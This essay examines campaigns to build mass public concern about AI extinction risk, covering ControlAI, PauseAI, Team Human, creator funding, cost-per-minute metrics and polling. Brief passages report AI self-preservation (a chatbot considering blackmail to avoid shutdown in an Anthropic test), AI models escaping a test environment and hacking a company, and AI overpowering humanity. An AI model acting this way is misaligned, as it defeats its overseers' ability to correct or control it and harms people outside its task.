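# Reaching one billion people: mass public concern as a route to AI policy

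## The goal of one billion people and the reasoning behind it

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe want the public to know about the danger and act on it. They hope a very large number of worried citizens, one billion in the most ambitious version, would push governments to restrain the companies and states that build the most capable systems. So they make videos, buy advertising, hold protests, write to legislators and gather signatures from scientists and celebrities.

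The danger they have in mind comes from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Nobody has built it yet, though several leading companies are trying. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, a primer from the campaign group ControlAI, warns that people may lose control of future systems, and that systems more capable than any country could then overpower humanity. A system could do this without malice if it pursued aims its makers never intended and outthought anyone who tried to switch it off.

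Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a nightmare scenario in which AI begins to improve AI faster than people can understand or contain the process. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend, joined the company's board in September 2026. He wrote that week that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean losing control of it for good, and that "most people could die". A one-sentence statement from 2023, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, had already ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

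Campaigners disagree about how much to ask for. ControlAI wants an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement with a presence in more than fifteen countries, wants a pause, which means halting the development of more capable general AI, usually by treaty, until stated safety conditions are met. The conditions in PauseAI's *Theory of Change* are that people know how to do the work safely and have it under democratic control. A pause would restrict development sooner than a ban on superintelligence, because it would stop work on general systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

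The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, issued its own call for a prohibition in October 2025. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) counted more than 800 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Public support is therefore one of the conditions for lifting the ban, as well as a means of getting it adopted.

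### Where the figure comes from

The figure of one billion has no known author, date or published plan behind it, and nobody seems to have defined what it counts. The campaigns whose plans are public use other measures. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), ControlAI's appeal to large donors about artificial superintelligence (ASI), aims for about two billion advertising impressions in the United States. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge for a global slowdown, advertises the backing of creators with more than 300 million subscribers. *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, a small-grant application on Manifund, forecasts 6.5 million views in twenty weeks in the ordinary case. Another Manifund application, *Videos covering AI news and politics*, aims for a majority of people to understand the basic case against rushing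 ahead. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) invites supporters to help build "the largest public campaign on AI in history" but gives no number.

One billion is therefore best treated as a round number that shows the scale of the ambition, and how hard it is to reach depends on what is counted. An impression is one showing of an advertisement or video, and the same person may account for dozens. Subscriber totals can also count people more than once, since one viewer can follow ten channels. Miotti and colleagues use a marketing rule of thumb that a person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. By that rule, reaching a billion people takes up to ten billion impressions per message. At the average YouTube price they cite, about $9 per thousand impressions, that would cost about $90 million, a large sum for a charity but a small one for an AI company. Getting a billion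 people *concerned* would be a much larger achievement, and none of these plans depends on a billion people being *active*.

### From the inside strategy to the outside strategy

For years, most advocates followed the inside strategy of persuading officials and experts directly, rather than the outside strategy of pressing them through the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described about a decade in which donors aimed their money at elite institutions, before the same circles in Berkeley began coaching people who make videos about romance novels and tech tips. The inside strategy made sense because few people make decisions about AI, the subject is technical, and a mass campaign can garble a message or attach it to one political party. Some organisers recall that grassroots work was close to taboo among the philanthropists and researchers who dominated the field.

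Several disappointments changed minds. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In October 2025, Axios reported that those most worried about AI had lost influence with American policymakers under an administration that backed fast development.

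Miotti and colleagues, who lead ControlAI, also say that most of the lawmakers they met, in more than 300 meetings, had never heard anyone explain extinction risk. They blame experts who voice their fears at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area but soften them in public. They found that politicians thought signing one statement was a strangely weak response from someone who expected human extinction.

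Some critics go further and think that warning the powerful made things worse. Worry about AI was among the motives for founding OpenAI and later Anthropic, now two of the leading developers. These critics think a government that grasps how powerful AI could become may want it all the more. Defenders of lobbying answer that entrepreneurs and researchers always start companies and build new technology, whereas a democratic government divides decisions among many people, which favours caution. Neither side has much evidence beyond a handful of cases, but the dispute also matters for the outside strategy, because a campaign that reaches a billion people will reach generals and investors too.

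The inside strategy is still in use. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. ControlAI itself spends much of its time in legislators' offices, so the two strategies are better understood as kinds of work than as separate groups of people.

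### ControlAI: awareness as the bottleneck

Miotti and colleagues start with the goal of a treaty and work backwards. Only the executive branch of a government can negotiate one, and executives rarely take bold positions alone; they follow what colleagues, legislators, the press and voters seem to want. So the pressure must come from many of these groups at once, or officials will dismiss it as the concern of one faction. It must also be about extinction specifically, because a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, and officials who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures when they realize this. ControlAI therefore campaigns only on extinction, and its managers count it a failure if staff drift into talking about job losses.

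Proponents of the goal think the obstacle is simple ignorance, and they report that one honest conversation is often enough to bring someone on board. They also think the politics are unusually favorable. Fights over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side spends to cancel out the other, whereas almost nobody of any party wants to die. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who agree that extinction would be bad can still disagree about how likely it is, and AI companies could create an opposing side just by encouraging doubt about that likelihood.

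The group works like a sales department, trying to raise a number at every stage. It briefs lawmakers, asks them to publicly support a statement, then counts the speeches and articles that mention extinction. By its own figures, about half of the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the campaign, more than 110 in all, and one employee in Canada with no earlier policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year. These are real results for a team of fewer than fifteen, but they measure actions that are easy for a politician to take. The British statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is well short of a prohibition, and signing it does not commit a lawmaker to vote for anything.

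With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and extend its British operation to the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies. It would spend $16 million on advertising, which ControlAI estimates would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions, depending on price. About 800 million impressions in the US would be enough to show every adult roughly three advertisements, or a chosen tenth of adults thirty. The authors prefer the narrower target because, by their rule of thumb, even two billion impressions spread evenly come to seven or eight per adult, divided among several messages.

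The plan then relies on viewers to put pressure on lawmakers. ControlAI has about 180,000 email subscribers and expects two million within a year at the higher budget. Around 2% of subscribers act when an email asks them to contact a lawmaker, so two million subscribers would send some 40,000 messages per request, or about 90 for each seat in the House of Representatives. That is a modest number if spread evenly, but the group would focus on a few states, where the messages would be more noticeable.

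Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at roughly 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They say in a footnote that these numbers come mostly from gut feeling, after considering six barriers. Overcoming them would require, among other things, that the issue become one of the top ten in the US and two or three other major countries, and that China either join the ban or be deterred by a coalition strong enough to enforce it. If all six must be overcome, a 10% overall chance requires about a 68% chance of overcoming each one. At 50% each, the overall chance is below 2%. The estimate reflects the founders' confidence, and the plan gives outsiders no way to judge whether the chance is 10% or 1%.

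### PauseAI: politicians without a constituency

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who accepts the case made in an excellent briefing but does nothing. Acting would put her in conflict with an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about AI. A better briefing would not help, because she is already convinced. She lacks a constituency, meaning a group of voters or citizens whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue.

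Something like this story happened at a conference PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, where the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and the organisation quoting her offers the kind of support she asked for. Her request can also be a polite way to decline. Still, politicians say the same to campaigners of every kind, and they lose nothing by meaning it.

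da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty;
- enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying outside unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework ready for use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI offers to work on the public mandate, the political will and the readiness for events, and leaves elite agreement and treaty design to experts and policy organisations. Its plan depends heavily on the readiness for events. PauseAI expects a pause to follow a shock that briefly makes the unthinkable possible, which the movement writers Mark and Paul Engler call a whirlwind. A group that starts organising after the shock will be too late. This gives PauseAI a reason to build membership even in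 years when policy does not move, but it also makes the theory hard to test, since a lack of results can always be explained by saying that the moment has not come.

They judge a movement's strength by the qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly said impress leaders: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They therefore do not worry if constituents' letters are clumsy, because a thousand letters still show a legislator that a thousand people cared enough to write.

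ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about what a convinced public still lacks. In a poll released with the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development as it stood. This is a problem for ControlAI's view, because if most people already lean that way and little happens, ignorance can't be the only obstacle. ControlAI replies that agreeing with a poll statement is different from knowing that AI could kill everyone, and that only this knowledge makes people accept the downsides of a ban. That is plausible, but it concedes that the belief has to be strong as well as common, which is close to PauseAI's view. On this evidence, PauseAI better explains why sympathetic politicians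 don't act, but whether its approach would work depends on how many people it can organise.

A newer American group, Humans in Control, shares that diagnosis but differs in framing, meaning which harm or value its message puts first. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and it hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its volunteers talk about jobs, child safety, scams and data centres as well as loss of control, and its leaders say that grassroots pressure alone will not produce a treaty. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* supports this broader approach. In its message tests with 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. ControlAI's objection still applies, because people mobilised over jobs may accept a law on jobs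 and stop campaigning.

### The chain from reach to law

Together, these plans imply a theory of change, which is a chain of causes by which campaigners expect an activity to produce a result. The chain has six links. People must encounter the message (reach), accept it (belief), and give it weight against everything else they care about (salience). Some of them must join others in a form that politicians can see (organisation). Governments must then act (government response), and the action must last beyond the news cycle and the next election (lasting law).

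The table starts with one billion people and applies a rate at each step of the chain. The rates are all invented and serve only to illustrate how they multiply.

| Link | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: see the message often enough to remember it | starting point | 1,000,000,000 |
| Belief: accept that superintelligence could cause extinction | 20% | 200,000,000 |
| Salience: let the issue affect their vote or their time | 10% | 20,000,000 |
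| Organisation: join a group or list that can call on them | 10% | 2,000,000 |
| Government response: live where the government acts | 25% | 500,000 |
| Lasting law: live where the resulting law survives | 50% | 250,000 |

ControlAI's record gives a rough check on the organisation line in the table. The group has gained about one email subscriber for every 1,100 impressions. At ten impressions per person, reaching a billion people would produce about nine million subscribers, more than four times the table's figure. But only about 2,000 of the group's 180,000 subscribers have committed to five minutes of action a week. At that rate, only about 100,000 of the nine million would make the same commitment. The value of reaching a billion people therefore depends heavily on whether "organised" means subscribing to emails or taking regular action.

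Errors in the estimated rates of belief, salience and organisation also compound. If all three rates were half as high, the two million organised people would fall to 250,000, and if all three were twice as high, there would be 16 million. Nobody knows any of these rates to within a factor of two. Still, doubling the share of believers who care enough to act does as much good as doubling the audience. *Stop chasing views*, an essay for people who make AI safety media, makes a similar case by treating impact as views multiplied by impact per view. It suggests that people are more likely to sign letters and donate consistently once they have spent about 25 hours with the subject.

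In practice, the rates will not simply multiply. Organised people recruit their friends, so a later link can increase an earlier one, and Miotti and colleagues expect such effects to overwhelm their forecasts at the largest budgets. A disaster could raise salience within a week. Opponents can also organise and lower any of the rates. Nor do governments respond in proportion to a movement's size. A government either signs a treaty or doesn't, so a movement may gain nothing for years and then a great deal at once.

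### One person in eight, and where they live

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so one billion is about 12% of humanity. If the billion were spread across countries in proportion to population, it would include about 42 million Americans and 170 million people in China. It could also come entirely from India and include no voters in a country with a leading AI company. The G7 countries have fewer than 800 million people in total, so a campaign that reached everyone in them would still fall more than 200 million short of the goal.

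For a treaty, the number of people reached matters less than which countries they live in. ControlAI chose the G7 because these are the most powerful countries it believes campaigners can influence democratically, and it would spend about 60% of its advertising money in the US. China is harder to influence this way because its citizens cannot vote out their leaders and its censors block YouTube and Instagram, where most of the English-language campaigning happens. A billion people reached through those platforms would include very few people in China. ControlAI hopes that China's leaders would join out of national interest, or that a coalition of other states could deter them, but reaching a billion people would not guarantee either outcome.

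Humans in Control is building teams in the American states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, rather than trying to reach a set number of people worldwide. Candidates in those states meet voters in person, and many have yet to settle their views on AI. A few thousand persistent volunteers there might do more to influence the next president than a hundred million viewers elsewhere.

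## Reaching people through creators, films and advertising

Campaign groups have small audiences, so most of them pay or persuade others to spread their message. ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video the group paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science series by the YouTuber Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

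Creators who carry a campaign's message also share their own opinions with the same audience. Green said he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI bought 1.8 million views on a channel whose host doubts ControlAI's central claim. His doubts may make the episode more credible to sceptics, but his regular viewers will hear them too.

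Some creators cover AI risk full time. Drew Spartz's channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, and one of its videos reached 10 million views. Subscriber counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people will see any one video, and can be too high or too low.

### Training creators and buying advertisements

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trains people who already have a following. For eight weeks, 60% of what its fellows post must be about AI's effects on society, which can mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Most of the dozen or so fellows in one recent group were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. One of them, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and many viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. Viewers of the AI channel Species have probably already come across other AI channels, so a creator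 like Oganah is likely to reach more new people per view.

The Future of Life Institute pays for content directly. It has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. It has also put $8 million into an advertising campaign. At $9 per thousand impressions, the price ControlAI uses for YouTube, $8 million would buy about 890 million impressions, or roughly three for each American adult. That is less than half the minimum of seven in the marketers' rule of thumb.

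The institute calls much of this work "pro-human", a label broad enough to cover concerns about jobs, children and extinction. It has a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign named Protect What's Human. After the November 2026 midterm elections, its head of US policy said in *Statement* that the pro-human movement was winning (Kleinman, 2026).

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the dangers of AI, takes much longer to watch than an advertisement. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views when the Inquirer reported on it, though that figure doesn't show how many people watched the film. One of its producers is Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. According to HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Kwan also prompted the founding of the coalition, which hopes to unite Hollywood's artists and crews with YouTubers and podcasters. The coalition's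 slogan is about protecting human creativity, and many of the people it could bring in will care more about their livelihoods than about superintelligence.

### Team Human

The largest attempt to enlist creators, Team Human, began in autumn 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced it in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* sets out a more specific plan than its two-sentence pledge. Governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, the US and China would slow down together, and an international watchdog would check that they did. The site cites the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as precedents.

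People who sign give a postal code so that the campaign can send their signature to their own representative. This is sensible because it identifies viewers to their representative as constituents. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels before the end of the year.

The claimed total of more than 300 million subscribers counts many people more than once, and some of the channels, such as Fun Squad, are popular with children, who can't vote. A few channels also account for much of the total. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83 million subscribers, over a quarter of the total, and the five largest channels together have about 165 million, more than half. A creator can also sign a pledge without ever making a video about it.

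The creators' reasons for signing vary as well. Joseph's Machines cited a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment. All three back a slowdown, but a law on misinformation might satisfy Hoyos without slowing AI development.

The number of signatures would be a much better measure of the campaign than the number of subscribers. Team Human's site displayed no signature count in early October 2026, and no total appears to have come out since. The nearest comparison is Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration that asks each signer to pass it on to friends. It had 340,000 signatures in September 2026, toward a target of one million. Team Human's pledge would have about 300,000 signatures if one in a thousand of the campaign's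 claimed subscribers signed, and about three million if one in a hundred did.

### Measuring a minute of attention

Views, subscribers and signatures are hard to compare with each other or with money. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund, proposed a common unit in September 2025. He wanted an equivalent for AI safety of GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, calculated:

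Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch took views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless the creator supplied real data. The other three terms are judgements about quality:

- **Qa, quality of audience.** A random member of the human population counts as 1. Influential, wealthy or unusually talented viewers count for more, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
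- **Qf, fidelity of message.** This covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-established explainer of AI safety, counts as 1. If three minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, that video scores one third.
- **Qm, alignment of message.** This runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants people to hear. The ideal message scores 1, one the evaluator values half as much scores 0.5, and the exact opposite scores −1.

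A 12-minute video with 100,000 views yields 396,000 viewer minutes if viewers watch 33% of it on average. If the audience scores 3, fidelity 0.5 and alignment 1, the adjusted total is 594,000. Because the factors multiply, an evaluator who doubles two of them makes the video look four times as good.

Abramovitch divided each channel's quality-adjusted minutes by its production cost, counting a market wage for unpaid creators and subtracting advertising and sponsorship income. He concluded that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earned money did best, as did well-made videos of five to thirty minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

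| Channel | Cost counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Species | $200,000, half of it for Spartz's time | Among the most cost-effective |
| Cognitive Revolution (podcast) | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | Among the most cost-effective |
| Robert Miles | About $1 million over ten years | 31.6 million minutes, or 32 per dollar before quality adjustment |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | The most views, but eighth in adjusted minutes per dollar |
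| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | About a million views in its early run, or 8 views per dollar |
| The Inside View (TikTok clips) | About $24,000 | 18 minutes per dollar, later corrected to about 160 |

Michaël Trazzi, who runs The Inside View, disputed the last row. He said that Abramovitch had underestimated his channel's viewing time by a factor of ten and had counted as a cost weeks of work that no grant had paid for. Trazzi's own figure was 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch defended counting unpaid time because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. That is a good reason, and with the corrected viewing time and the full cost, the figure is about 160, still nearly nine times the published score.

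Miles's score also depends heavily on a judgement about his audience, which Abramovitch gave a 12. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, so a full mark for alignment would lift his 32 minutes per dollar to about 380. Abramovitch rated the audience so highly because nearly everyone he asked about AI safety creators named Miles first, and a few said they had gone into the field partly because of him. That rating makes much more sense for recruiting researchers than for a campaign aimed at a billion people, whose average member can't score far above 1.

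### Ten minutes each for a billion people

Reaching one billion people for ten minutes each takes ten billion viewer minutes. At an assumed 120 minutes per dollar, this would cost about $83 million, or just over eight cents per person. That rate is somewhat below Abramovitch's range for good channels. But his range includes the bonus for valuable audiences, so the unadjusted rates are a better guide, and they differ enormously.

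| Way of getting the minutes | Minutes per dollar | Cost of ten billion minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The Inside View's TikTok clips, as corrected | 160 | $63 million |
| Assumed rate | 120 | $83 million |
| Robert Miles's videos, unadjusted | 32 | $316 million |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | $1 billion |
| Paying YouTube to promote existing videos | 8 | $1.25 billion |

The last two rows use Abramovitch's estimates that the world average income is $6 an hour and that a promoted view of about 15 seconds costs three cents. On these estimates, paying people to watch would be cheaper than advertising to them. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million American viewers, also buys about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's $8 million would reach only about 6.4 million people for ten minutes each.

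The $83 million estimate is probably too low for several reasons, one of which is that audiences overlap. Trazzi observed in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the different channels. Much of the new viewing would therefore come from people who have already watched ten minutes. If half of all minutes went to such people, the cost would double to about $167 million.

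Language is another obstacle. Most of these channels are in English, which roughly 1.5 billion people speak at any level, so an English-only campaign would have to reach about two thirds of them. Dubbing is now cheap, but a dubbed American presenter doesn't have the trust that a popular creator in Hindi or Indonesian has built over years. Campaigners would have to find such creators and win them over country by country. Advertising costs less in poorer countries, though, which would make up for part of this extra work.

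The cost of each new viewer would also rise, because YouTube first shows a video to the people most likely to enjoy it, who are cheap to reach. Suppose the first hundred million people cost $8.3 million, as in the simple calculation, and each further hundred million cost 20% more than the one before. The 20% is invented, but some increase is very likely. The last hundred million would then cost about $43 million, and the whole billion $216 million. Doubling that to account for overlap brings the total to more than $430 million. Abramovitch points out that his figures are averages, while a donor should want to know what additional money would buy.

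Donors might pay less if the best channels eventually fund themselves through advertising and sponsorship, as Abramovitch expects. Cognitive Revolution already covers much of its cost this way. Team Human is attractive because a creator with a hundred million viewers who takes up the subject out of conviction costs a campaign almost nothing.

Current spending is far below any of these totals. The institute's $100,000 a month would buy 144 million minutes a year at the assumed rate, enough for about 14 million people. At that pace, reaching a billion people would take almost 70 years.

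### Views, people and action

Even view counts can mislead. Trazzi complained that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had about one million, while some 12 million had gone to three videos about nuclear war and autonomous weapons. Abramovitch accepted that the podcast estimate had a wide margin of error.

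Trazzi also suspected some podcasts of buying much of their audience through advertising. He estimated that a video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than normal, which suggests that few viewers chose to watch it. Abramovitch did not mind, because the calculation already includes the cost of advertising and a paid view can still introduce somebody to the subject. This addresses the concern about cost, but a person who sits through an advertisement may be much less attentive than one who sought out the video, and the formula gives their minutes equal weight unless the evaluator rates the audience lower.

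Another objection is that the hundredth minute probably changes a viewer less than the first. One critic would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour in depth, even though the second option adds up to more viewing time. Abramovitch agreed that returns diminish but thought the decline was not steep, and he would choose five or six million people watching the hour over 100 million watching the introduction. If he is right, a billion brief contacts is a poor way to spend the money. Ten billion minutes of viewing could instead give some 6.7 million people 25 hours each, about the length of an introductory course.

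Trazzi's main objection was that people can watch for hours and do nothing. In May 2025 a little-known channel, Siliconversations, made a video urging viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails. If it produced under 2,000, that is fewer than one email for every 700 views.

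Trazzi thinks the difference arose because the whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email, whereas other videos mention an action at the end or leave a link below. That seems likely to be a large part of the explanation. But the two channels also have different audiences, and a small channel's loyal followers may be more willing to do what its creator asks. We shouldn't expect a billion views to produce 25 million emails.

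He proposed replacing viewer minutes with views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view. He later added a factor for whether the work fills a gap and another for originality, since a fifth video about the same scenario changes a viewer's mind less than something new. The proposal built on Abramovitch's earlier comments that he wanted to buy engagement or action, such as protests, letters to government and career changes. But Abramovitch thought longer videos were the better way to get it, and had asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long.

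Both have a point. Trazzi's measure counts actions taken outside YouTube, so it is better for a campaign that wants to move legislators, provided that organisations publish the numbers. But he admits that it would undervalue a video that leads to a career change several years later. It also favours whichever action is easiest, and an email that takes seconds to send may not impress a politician who receives thousands like it. Neither measure records whether viewers changed their minds. Finding that out requires an experiment with a comparison group.

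### Sponsorship and dramatic titles

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a short label when they do. This works reasonably well for a single sponsored episode, because viewers can see that somebody paid for it and take that into account. A grant or fellowship is harder to label. A Frame fellow may sincerely choose every topic and still have to meet a quota, and followers who came for romance novels can't know about the quota unless the fellow tells them.

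A video can name its sponsor without making the sponsor's aims clear. Some videos backed by AI safety groups don't mention catastrophe, and instead explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. A viewer could notice the sponsor and still not realise that it wants an international ban. Saying so plainly might make the video less persuasive, but a campaign that asks the public to distrust secretive companies has a lot to lose if it appears to be hiding its own influence.

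Titles raise a similar problem, because drama helps a video spread. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new word had some basis, since Anthropic's researchers had also run a deliberately contrived test in which models could let a fictional executive die. But viewers who took the title to mean an AI had killed someone were wrong.

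The Siliconversations video was titled *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was sending the email, which took 17 seconds. The title is a stretch, but it is also a joke about YouTube titles, and the video accurately described what viewers could do. The "murder" title is harder to defend because it changes what people believe about the evidence, and many who scroll past will remember it without ever seeing the explanation.

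Spartz has since moved from industry news toward stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, because he thinks storytelling reaches "the most primal caveman emotion". A video clearly labelled as fiction can be as frightening as its makers want without misreporting an experiment.

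## What changes people's minds about AI risk

A campaign that reaches people still has to persuade them, and many Americans already agree with part of what campaigners say. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

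*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. Only about half or slightly fewer felt the same about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI down.

The answers a poll offers affect results like these. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll that asked a similar question but let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. The share who said "too quickly" was 63%, almost the same as in the later AP-NORC poll, but only 21% said "about right" or "too slowly", compared with 35% in the AP-NORC poll. The comparison is rough because the polls were seven months apart, but it suggests that people without a firm view tend to pick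 "about right" when they have to choose. The majority who think AI is moving too fast looks fairly solid.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. The word "potentially" makes this easy to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably be somewhat concerned.

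The same poll is less encouraging for campaigns about superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who mainly fear criminals or governments using AI may want rules on how it is used rather than a limit on how capable it becomes.

Support for a halt also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for AI companies in general, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it. The questions cover different systems, but many people who support a prohibition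 when a pollster proposes one would probably accept a milder policy.

### How views differ between surveys and countries

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. It left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because their results can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

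All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the positive group varied widely. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, leaving only 9% who were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. Depending on the question, a report can accurately say that about a tenth or about a third of Americans feel positive about AI.

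In the 32-country survey behind Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), Americans were more pessimistic than most about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future.

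A billion concerned people are harder to find than American polls suggest, because the largest untapped audiences are in countries such as India and Indonesia, where many people associate AI with opportunity. Messages that work in Ohio mostly confirm existing suspicions, and a campaign that uses them in Jakarta may first have to overcome some enthusiasm for AI.

### Many believers, few priorities

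People can agree that AI is dangerous and still care more about the price of food. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll by the magazine The Argument that measured both belief in the danger and its priority among 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. The table compares its results with Quinnipiac's. The share of respondents who agree falls as the concern described in the question gets stronger.

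| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| Very concerned about this | US adults, September 2026 | 38% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of my two top issues | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |

Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction was likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who included it. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Rounding could shift that 7% by several points either way, but only a much larger error would make belief in extinction look like a strong source of political commitment.

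In both the American poll and the invented rates for a campaign reaching one billion people, 2% believe in the danger and let it affect their vote or their time. The poll has more believers, but a smaller share of them are that committed, so a campaign in the US would probably gain more from making existing believers care than from finding new ones.

ControlAI distinguishes between agreeing with a pollster and truly believing something. That distinction applies here too, since few people who expected their children to die from AI would rank AI below health care as an issue. But this implies that polls greatly overstate how many people hold the belief ControlAI wants to spread.

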